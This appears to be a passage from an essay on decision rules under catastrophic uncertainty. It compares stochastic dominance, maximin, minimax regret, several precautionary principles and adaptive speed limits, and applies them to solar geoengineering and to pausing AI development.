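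Stochastic dominance can also show whether it helps to split a risk. Chen and Wang describe how splitting can backfire when two independent losses follow the same power law with an index of 1 or below. Taking half of each is then more likely to produce a loss above any large threshold than taking the whole of one. For very large losses, splitting raises the chance by about 15% if the index is 0.8. If the index were 3, it would cut the chance to about a quarter of what it is with one whole loss. So a government can't assume that dividing its effort between two dangerous precautions is safer than choosing one, unless it knows something about their tails.

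Tarsney more boldly proposes that people may choose any option that no other option dominates. This looks far too permissive. It would allow someone to choose a 51% chance of saving ten lives over a 50% chance of saving a thousand, because the first is slightly more likely to save anyone.

Tarsney answers that people are also uncertain about things their choice doesn't affect. Suppose we care about the total number of lives saved, including an unknown number saved by other people. An extra thousand lives then raises the chance that the total passes any given number much more than an extra ten does. If the uncertainty about other people's results has tails that fall exponentially or more slowly, a spread of only a few lives is enough to make the second option dominate.

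More generally, Tarsney proves that with enough background uncertainty, the option with the better average dominates. Much more uncertainty is needed if that option is better only because of a tiny chance of an extreme result. Tarsney's rule can therefore match expected value in ordinary decisions but allow people to turn down bets that resemble Pascal's Wager.

In the example of A and B, with enough background uncertainty, A dominates if the cap is below 3.9 billion units and B dominates if it is above. B can also dominate with no cap, but if the background uncertainty has exponential tails, they have to fall very slowly, by about 63% for every five billion units. Someone with less background uncertainty may choose either option.

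Tarsney thinks that anyone who cares about the total value in the world has a great deal of background uncertainty, since nobody knows how much value there is. His method works less well for the worst catastrophes, because it assumes that the background value doesn't depend on the choice, and human extinction would destroy most of the value that people were uncertain about.

Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, rejects Tarsney's claim that neither option is better unless one dominates, and treats dominance as a backup when expected values fail. This use of dominance is more sensible, because dominance gives a very secure answer when it gives one at all, and people in the example can often still compare expected losses under a cap.

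### Facts that would settle a direction

A low enough limit on the possible loss would settle which risk is worse. Two tail curves can cross far beyond the worst possible loss, and then the crossing doesn't matter. Masking only a little warming might limit the loss from a termination shock in this way. For losing control of a superintelligence, the only known limit is the loss of everyone and of all future generations.

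Evidence that both choices could lead to the same kind of disaster would also help. Severe warming and a termination shock might both cause their worst losses through famine and war. If the tails had the same shape for that reason, the choice less likely to start such a disaster would be better. Similarly, if the worst outcome of both pausing AI and continuing is human extinction, people who care mainly about preventing extinction need only compare the chance of it under each choice, without estimating a tail index. Those chances depend on disputed judgements about how quickly safety research works and how dangerous the world is without advanced AI.

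The tail indexes have to be estimated, and the usual method, which Chen and Wang describe, uses only the largest losses, often the top 1% to 5% of a sample. The estimate's typical error is roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of losses used. Reducing the error to 0.05, half the difference between A and B, would require about 300 extreme losses, which means a sample of 6,000 to 30,000 losses.

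There are no data on past losses for these geoengineering and AI risks, because no one has ever stopped a large geoengineering programme, paused AI for years or lost control of a superintelligence. Simulations of geoengineering being stopped can't replace these data, since their death tolls would depend on the modellers' assumptions.

Data from other disasters give different answers depending on which disasters people choose. The falls in national output that Nordhaus examines have tail indexes of about 2 to 4, so their average is finite. Chen and Wang report indexes of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents and cyberattacks, and below 1 for deaths in pandemics and major earthquakes. Ordinary averages may be good enough if geoengineering and AI disasters resemble the falls in output, but the cap could decide the ranking if they resemble pandemics.

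## Which decision rules still recommend a direction

Comparing expected losses requires probabilities, and for extreme losses it can also require a cap on the losses that nobody knows how to set. Other decision rules need less information. Some compare only the worst outcomes, and others forbid certain kinds of danger however unlikely they are. These rules can recommend a direction when comparing expected losses can't, but sometimes only because the people using them leave out a danger on one side.

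### Avoiding the worst outcome

The maximin rule picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. To apply it, people need to know what could happen under each option and which of the worst outcomes is worse, but not the probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea how likely these outcomes are should presumably choose B, but might prefer A if they knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million.

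The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin was reasonable only when nobody can estimate the probabilities, the chooser cares little about gaining more than the rule guarantees, and the other options could have almost unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat has to be realistic. He argued that climate change meets these conditions, because stabilising emissions is affordable and warming may be catastrophic.

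Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that these conditions make the choice so easy that many other rules would recommend the same option. The conditions also don't fit an AI pause or a ban on solar geoengineering, because people would care a great deal about the cures or the cooling they gave up.

Many economists reject maximin because it seems to require infinite aversion to risk. People who followed it would give up any gain, however large and likely, to make the worst case slightly better. Sunstein answers that this objection assumes people know the probabilities, whereas maximin is for cases where they don't. But he also thinks such cases are rare. People can often say, for instance, that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1% and 5%, and maximin doesn't use that information.

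Even without probabilities, people can ask how much worse the worst case is and what they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin favours a ban, although $10 million is little to risk for the possibility of gaining $2 billion a year. A society that followed maximin everywhere could also spend all its resources on removing one potential catastrophe and have nothing left for a less terrible danger that is 90% likely.

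Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and caution doesn't require giving up very much. If racing ahead with AI and pausing it could both end in human extinction, their worst cases are equally bad and maximin recommends neither.

### Regret, and an example with three states

The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given state of the world is its loss minus the smallest loss any available option has in that state.

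The table below compares three AI policies using invented losses. In the last state, AI is safe and would also have prevented a catastrophe from another source, such as an engineered pandemic.

| Option | AI is dangerous | AI is safe | AI would have prevented another catastrophe | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long pause | 10 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Full speed | 100 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 90 |
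| Pause that ends or continues according to test results | 15 | 15 | 60 | 60 | 40 |

The long pause and full speed tie under maximin, since each could lose 100. Minimax regret favours the long pause because its maximum regret is smaller. The pause loses 80 more than full speed if AI would have prevented another catastrophe, while full speed loses 90 more than the pause if AI is dangerous.

Small changes in the numbers reverse this comparison. If full speed lost 99 instead of 100 when AI is dangerous, maximin would favour full speed, though minimax regret would still favour the pause. If full speed lost 5 instead of 20 in the last state, the pause's largest regret would rise to 95, and minimax regret would favour full speed.

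Regret can also change when someone adds an option that nobody would choose. Suppose a government considers a crash programme that is faster than full speed and loses 120, 30 and 5 in the three states. Its largest regret is 110, so the rule rejects it. But adding it raises the long pause's largest regret to 95, because the pause is now compared with a loss of 5 in the third state. The rule then ranks full speed above the pause. Anyone using this rule therefore has to know the loss from every option in every state and decide which options belong on the list.

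The pause that depends on test results ranks first under both rules. It avoids the largest losses at both extremes, although it isn't the best option in any single state.

This result assumes that the tests work. If they might pass a dangerous system, the table needs a fourth state, in which AI is dangerous and the tests miss it. The long pause would still lose 10 in that state, while full speed and the test-based pause would each lose 100. All three options would then tie under maximin. The test-based pause's largest regret would be 90, so the regret rule would recommend the long pause instead. Neither rule uses probabilities, so each gives the same result whether the tests miss one danger in a thousand or half of them.

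When probabilities are assigned, the best choice depends on how reliable the tests are. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI would have prevented another catastrophe. If the tests always work, the test-based pause has the lowest expected loss when the chance that AI is dangerous is between about 18% and 88%. If the tests miss one danger in five, the range narrows to 21–56%. Full speed is best below the range, and the long pause is best above it.

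### Sunstein's rule for catastrophes

In 2005, two years after arguing that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, Sunstein proposed narrower principles for catastrophic and irreversible harm. Under these principles, governments should take the full expected harm of a possible catastrophe seriously even if it is unlikely. They should also be willing to pay something extra for protection, as people do for insurance, and give more weight to the worst case when they can't estimate its probability.

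Treating precaution as insurance avoids paralysis because it lets people weigh one danger against another. But the argument applies to both dangers. A government that gives extra weight to avoiding a loss of control over AI should also give extra weight to avoiding having to face a pandemic without AI's help. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, the extra weight cancels out and the choice again depends on their probabilities.

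Knowing only the range of possible outcomes can be enough to choose a policy. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion, which is worth adopting whatever the probabilities are. This method doesn't work when the possible losses from either choice range from nothing to extinction.

Sunstein's 2024 essay ends by defending strong protective measures against catastrophes of unknown probability, including those from AI, when waiting to learn more would be unwise. He accepts that people may take too many precautions. Like the insurance argument, his argument holds only if the precautions aren't catastrophic themselves. He also warns that avoiding the worst case can mean losing "miracles".

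### Taleb's rule against ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reserve precaution for ruin, meaning a loss so complete that recovery is impossible, such as human extinction. Their rule forbids an action that might cause global ruin unless scientists are nearly certain it is safe, and the people proposing the action must provide the evidence. Applying the rule requires knowing whether the harm could spread worldwide and whether people could recover from it, but not how likely it is.

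One argument for the rule is that small risks of ruin add up, as the yearly risk of a termination does. A gambler who keeps betting everything will almost certainly lose it all eventually, however good the odds on each bet.

That is true only if the risk doesn't shrink quickly. If it started at one in 10,000 and halved with each exposure, the total risk could never exceed one in 5,000. The argument applies to state risk and transition risk, so it counts against endless waiting as well as repeated launches of more capable AI.

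Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely bad because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit can justify even a tiny chance of it. As Rendall pointed out, if ruin is infinitely bad, there is no way to rank two options that could both lead to it. Taleb and colleagues advise people to change their options until none of them can lead to ruin. That is good advice when people can follow it, but nobody knows whether there is any option for AI that can't lead to ruin.

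The rule is narrower than it may seem. Taleb and colleagues would apply it to genetically modified crops, because their genes can spread through ecosystems and the food supply, but not to small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident would do mostly local damage. The judgement about crops is disputable, and Sunstein thinks that using them as an example of potential catastrophe now looks badly out of date.

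Taleb and colleagues also say that harm grows faster than exposure, so the rule doesn't apply to a little pollution. By the same reasoning, the rule would allow a tiny outdoor test of solar geoengineering but forbid a programme that cooled the whole planet. They argue that people who distrust climate models should be more cautious about warming, since greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely. The rule therefore counts against both large-scale geoengineering and continued emissions. It supports rapid emissions cuts but gives no guidance on what to do if those cuts come too late.

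### Steel's consistency and efficiency tests

Steel tries to defend a more general precautionary principle against what he calls the dilemma objection, that weak versions are trivial and strong ones are self-contradictory.

Some common replies to this objection fail. Requiring a minimum amount of evidence doesn't help if the dangers of the precaution also meet that minimum. Considering only the danger people have in mind doesn't help either. A doctor may give antibiotics before surgery to prevent infection, for example, but any sensible policy on antibiotics also has to consider resistant bacteria. Governments also can't claim to be merely refraining from harm, because passing a regulation is an action.

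Steel builds each version of the principle from the three parts that Manson found: a harm, a standard of evidence and a remedy. One version, for example, says that people should phase out or greatly restrict an activity if there is a plausible scientific mechanism by which it could cause a catastrophe. A review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains the two tests that a version must pass:

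- **Consistency:** the version must not recommend against the same precaution that it recommends.
- **Efficiency:** the version must recommend less costly precautions over more costly ones.

Steel applies the consistency test to a carbon tax. Climate change could severely harm many millions of people, so it counts as a possible catastrophe. Estimates put the cost of an effective carbon tax at 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050, and Steel finds little reason to think this would cause an economic catastrophe. A version of the precautionary principle that restricts which outcomes count as possible catastrophes therefore recommends the tax without also forbidding it.

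A strong principle doesn't have to forbid everything, which answers Sunstein's logical point. People can choose a version whose standard for restriction the precaution doesn't meet. But whether a version passes this test depends on facts about the precaution. A long AI pause might lead to a catastrophe through a plausible mechanism, such as a war over enforcement. If so, the version that restricts AI also restricts the pause and fails the test.

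People could then change the precaution or the standard. A shorter pause with no international enforcement might pass the test. Changing the standard is riskier, because different standards can pass and still recommend opposite things. A standard that counts only extinction but accepts a plausible mechanism as evidence might restrict AI and allow a pause. One that counts any catastrophe but requires a precedent could allow AI, which has never caused a catastrophe, and forbid a pause that left people without protection from pandemics, which have happened before. Both standards could be consistent, so people couldn't use the test to choose between them.

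The efficiency test can rule out an indefinite halt if a pause would protect people equally well while sacrificing less. If the pause would protect them less, someone still has to decide how much the halt's extra safety is worth.

In the review, Manson objects that Steel never says exactly what makes a harm catastrophic, or how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy. Manson also objects that the same possible harm could count two or three times, because Steel wants caution to influence how scientists judge evidence, how governments choose a rule and how regulators apply it.

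Steel also appeals to history, where he finds many cases of too little precaution and relatively few of too much. That gives some support to precaution in general. But people harmed by the lack of a medicine are harder to identify than people harmed by a poison, so the historical record probably understates the harm from too much caution.

### Peterson's charge of incoherence

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson raised a different objection from Sunstein's by proving that even a mild precautionary rule conflicts with other requirements that seem reasonable.

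Peterson's rule compares two actions that could have equally bad "fatal" outcomes, meaning outcomes bad enough to call for precaution. People should prefer the action that is less likely to cause such an outcome, unless the outcome is negligibly unlikely or the difference in likelihood is too small to matter. Peterson combined this with three requirements:

- People can rank all their options without going round in a circle.
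- They never prefer an action if another does at least as well in every state of the world.
- They can always exactly balance a change in the chances of ordinary outcomes with some change in the chance of a fatal one.

No set of preferences can satisfy the rule and all three requirements. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepts the proof but rejects some of its assumptions. The proof assumes that people can list every possible outcome, but precaution may matter most when they can't. For example, nobody expected the gases in refrigerators and spray cans to damage the ozone layer. Boyer-Kassem also thinks that believers in precaution have no reason to accept the balancing requirement, because the principle is based on the idea that ordinary benefits can't make up for some outcomes.

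The last objection is that Peterson's rule counts only the most likely fatal outcome of each action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team has two ways to repair a leaking nuclear plant. The first could kill the team in one way, with a 10% chance. The second could kill them in five ways, each with a 4% chance, for a total of 20%. No sensible precautionary principle would recommend the repair that is twice as likely to kill the team, but Peterson's rule does, because it compares only 10% with 4%.

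Boyer-Kassem shows that Peterson's argument fails against some forms of precaution, but doesn't prove that any form is coherent. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) finds a stronger version of the problem. It assumes only that ordinary benefits can make up for some small enough increase in the chance of a catastrophe, which is a weaker assumption than an exact balance.

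Most people seem to accept this assumption. Stefánsson points out that they support AI research even if they know it may increase the risk of catastrophe, because it could also reduce traffic deaths and improve medical diagnoses. People who refuse all such trade-offs avoid the problem, but they would have to reject much useful technology.

Suppose a precautionary rule ignores any increase in the chance of catastrophe below one percentage point. A government considers ten steps in AI development, each of which adds half a point and brings enough benefits to make up for it. The rule recommends taking each step over stopping at the one before. But the ten steps together add five points, so the rule also ranks not starting above finishing, which makes the government's preferences cyclic.

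A rule with a fixed threshold avoids the circularity. It might reject any policy with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe and accept the rest. Three chemicals that each had a 0.4% chance would then pass if assessed separately, but they would fail as a group because their combined chance is about 1.2%, even if they didn't interact. To avoid this, a regulator would have to assess together every chemical that anyone might ever want to use.

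A regulator who approved AI models one at a time would have the same difficulty, and Gan's monthly ceiling on danger also allows a large total risk. Setting a limit on the total and deducting each approved model's risk from it would prevent the total from growing unnoticed. But this would favour early applicants, so the regulator would need a way to reserve part of the limit for more valuable uses.

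Stefánsson's results apply only where people can say that one outcome is more likely than another. In complete ignorance, nobody can make that comparison, but nobody can say that a precaution makes catastrophe less likely either. In his example, someone might judge that solar geoengineering reduces the chance of a warming catastrophe by more than it increases the chance of an unforeseen disaster. That judgement doesn't require exact probabilities and may be enough to choose a direction.

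### Why both sides claim irreversibility

Sunstein's other principle from 2005 is that when a harm is irreversible and people know little about it, they should be willing to give something up to keep the option of preventing it later. Suppose launching a technology gains 100 if it is safe and loses 300 if it is dangerous, and there is a 20% chance it is dangerous. Launching now gains 20 on average (80 minus 60). Waiting a year loses 10, but if a reliable test then shows whether the technology is safe, people can launch only if it is. Waiting then gains 70 on average (80 minus 10), which is 50 more than launching now, because people have kept the option not to launch.

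If people learn nothing during the year, waiting gains only 10 and launching now is better. Waiting could also cause its own irreversible loss. If that loss were another 300, waiting for the test would still be better unless waiting added more than a one-in-six chance of the loss.

Both sides in each debate can point to something irreversible. The release of an AI model can't be undone once people have downloaded it, and neither can deaths from a disease that AI would have cured. A large geoengineering programme commits the world to decades of particle injections, while a ban might let an ice sheet collapse. Manson notes that Steel uses "irreversible" for damage from which recovery takes a long time, a definition that nearly every serious harm could meet.

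It is more useful to compare choices by what people could still do afterwards, and how difficult or expensive that would be. A company's short pause is easier to undo than a treaty that dismantles data centres, and a small geoengineering programme is easier to stop than a large one. Keeping options open therefore favours small, temporary steps on both sides, provided that people learn from them.

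### Speed limits that change with the evidence

A government that wants to proceed in small steps also has to deal with companies that know more than it does and may want to go faster. The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model this situation in *Technology Speed Limits*.

In their model, a company decides how far to develop or deploy a technology and can never reverse what it has done. People can learn whether the technology is good or bad by using more of it, which may cause permanent harm, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and its interests make it more willing to take risks than society is. It might keep a larger share of the gains, for example, or suffer less of the harm.

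Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may have advanced by each date. The regulator bases the cap on how fast it would advance the technology if it were in control, and updates the cap as new information arrives. The company pays no tax or penalty below the cap and can't go above it.

The paper proves that, within the model, no policy has a better worst-case result than a cap on speed, whatever the company knows and however its interests differ from society's. If the company has no private information, no policy is better than letting the regulator choose the speed. If it does have private information, it may go slower than the cap. A company that is bolder than society would go slower only to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives, and society then benefits from the delay too.

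Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that if the technology has a finite number of levels, then among policies with the same guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace. That makes the policy more credible, since companies can't expect the regulator to abandon it once they have invested. The results still hold if the technology gradually becomes safer, perhaps because of safety research.

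The guarantee protects a regulator who doesn't know what the company knows or wants, but the regulator still has to start with a probability that AI is dangerous and put a value on each outcome. A regulator who thinks AI is very dangerous might begin with a cap that allows no progress, which is a pause, while one who thinks it is safe might set a cap so high that it makes no difference.

The model also includes only one company and no foreign rival. It assigns a value of zero to a world without the technology, so it treats lost protection as a missed benefit rather than a separate catastrophe. It supports changing the speed of AI development as evidence arrives, but does not estimate what that speed should be.

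### The rules applied to both cases

The table applies each rule to solar geoengineering and to an AI pause. The entries are inferences from the rules, not recommendations their authors have made.

| Rule | What people need to know | Solar geoengineering | AI pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | The worst outcome of each option | Opposes masking much warming if a termination during a global disaster would be worse than the worst warming without particles | No direction if both pausing and continuing could end in extinction |
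| Minimax regret | The loss from every option in every state | Probably favours research or a small programme over a ban on everything or a large programme | Favours a pause that depends on tests if the tests are reliable; otherwise the numbers decide |
| Sunstein's rule for catastrophic harm | Rough probabilities, losses and costs | Favours emissions cuts and research; favours deployment only if it lowers the total danger | Favours a pause if it removes more danger than it adds and the other costs are acceptable |
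| Sunstein's rule for irreversible harm | Which choices people could undo, and what they would learn by waiting | Favours research over either large-scale deployment or a research ban | Favours a short pause that people use for research; counts against a permanent halt |
| Taleb and colleagues' rule against ruin | Whether the harm could be worldwide and permanent | Opposes deployment on a planetary scale and also opposes continued emissions | Opposes building superintelligence without near-certainty that it is safe; no ranking if a pause also risks ruin |
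| Steel's version | Which dangers meet the chosen standard of harm and evidence | Supports a ban only if the danger of losing the cooling doesn't meet the same standard | Supports a pause only if the pause's own dangers don't meet the same standard |
| Adaptive speed limit | A starting probability of danger, the value of each outcome, and new evidence | Suggests a cap on cooling that starts low and rises only if the evidence is good | Suggests a cap on capability that stays where it is for as long as the evidence is bad |
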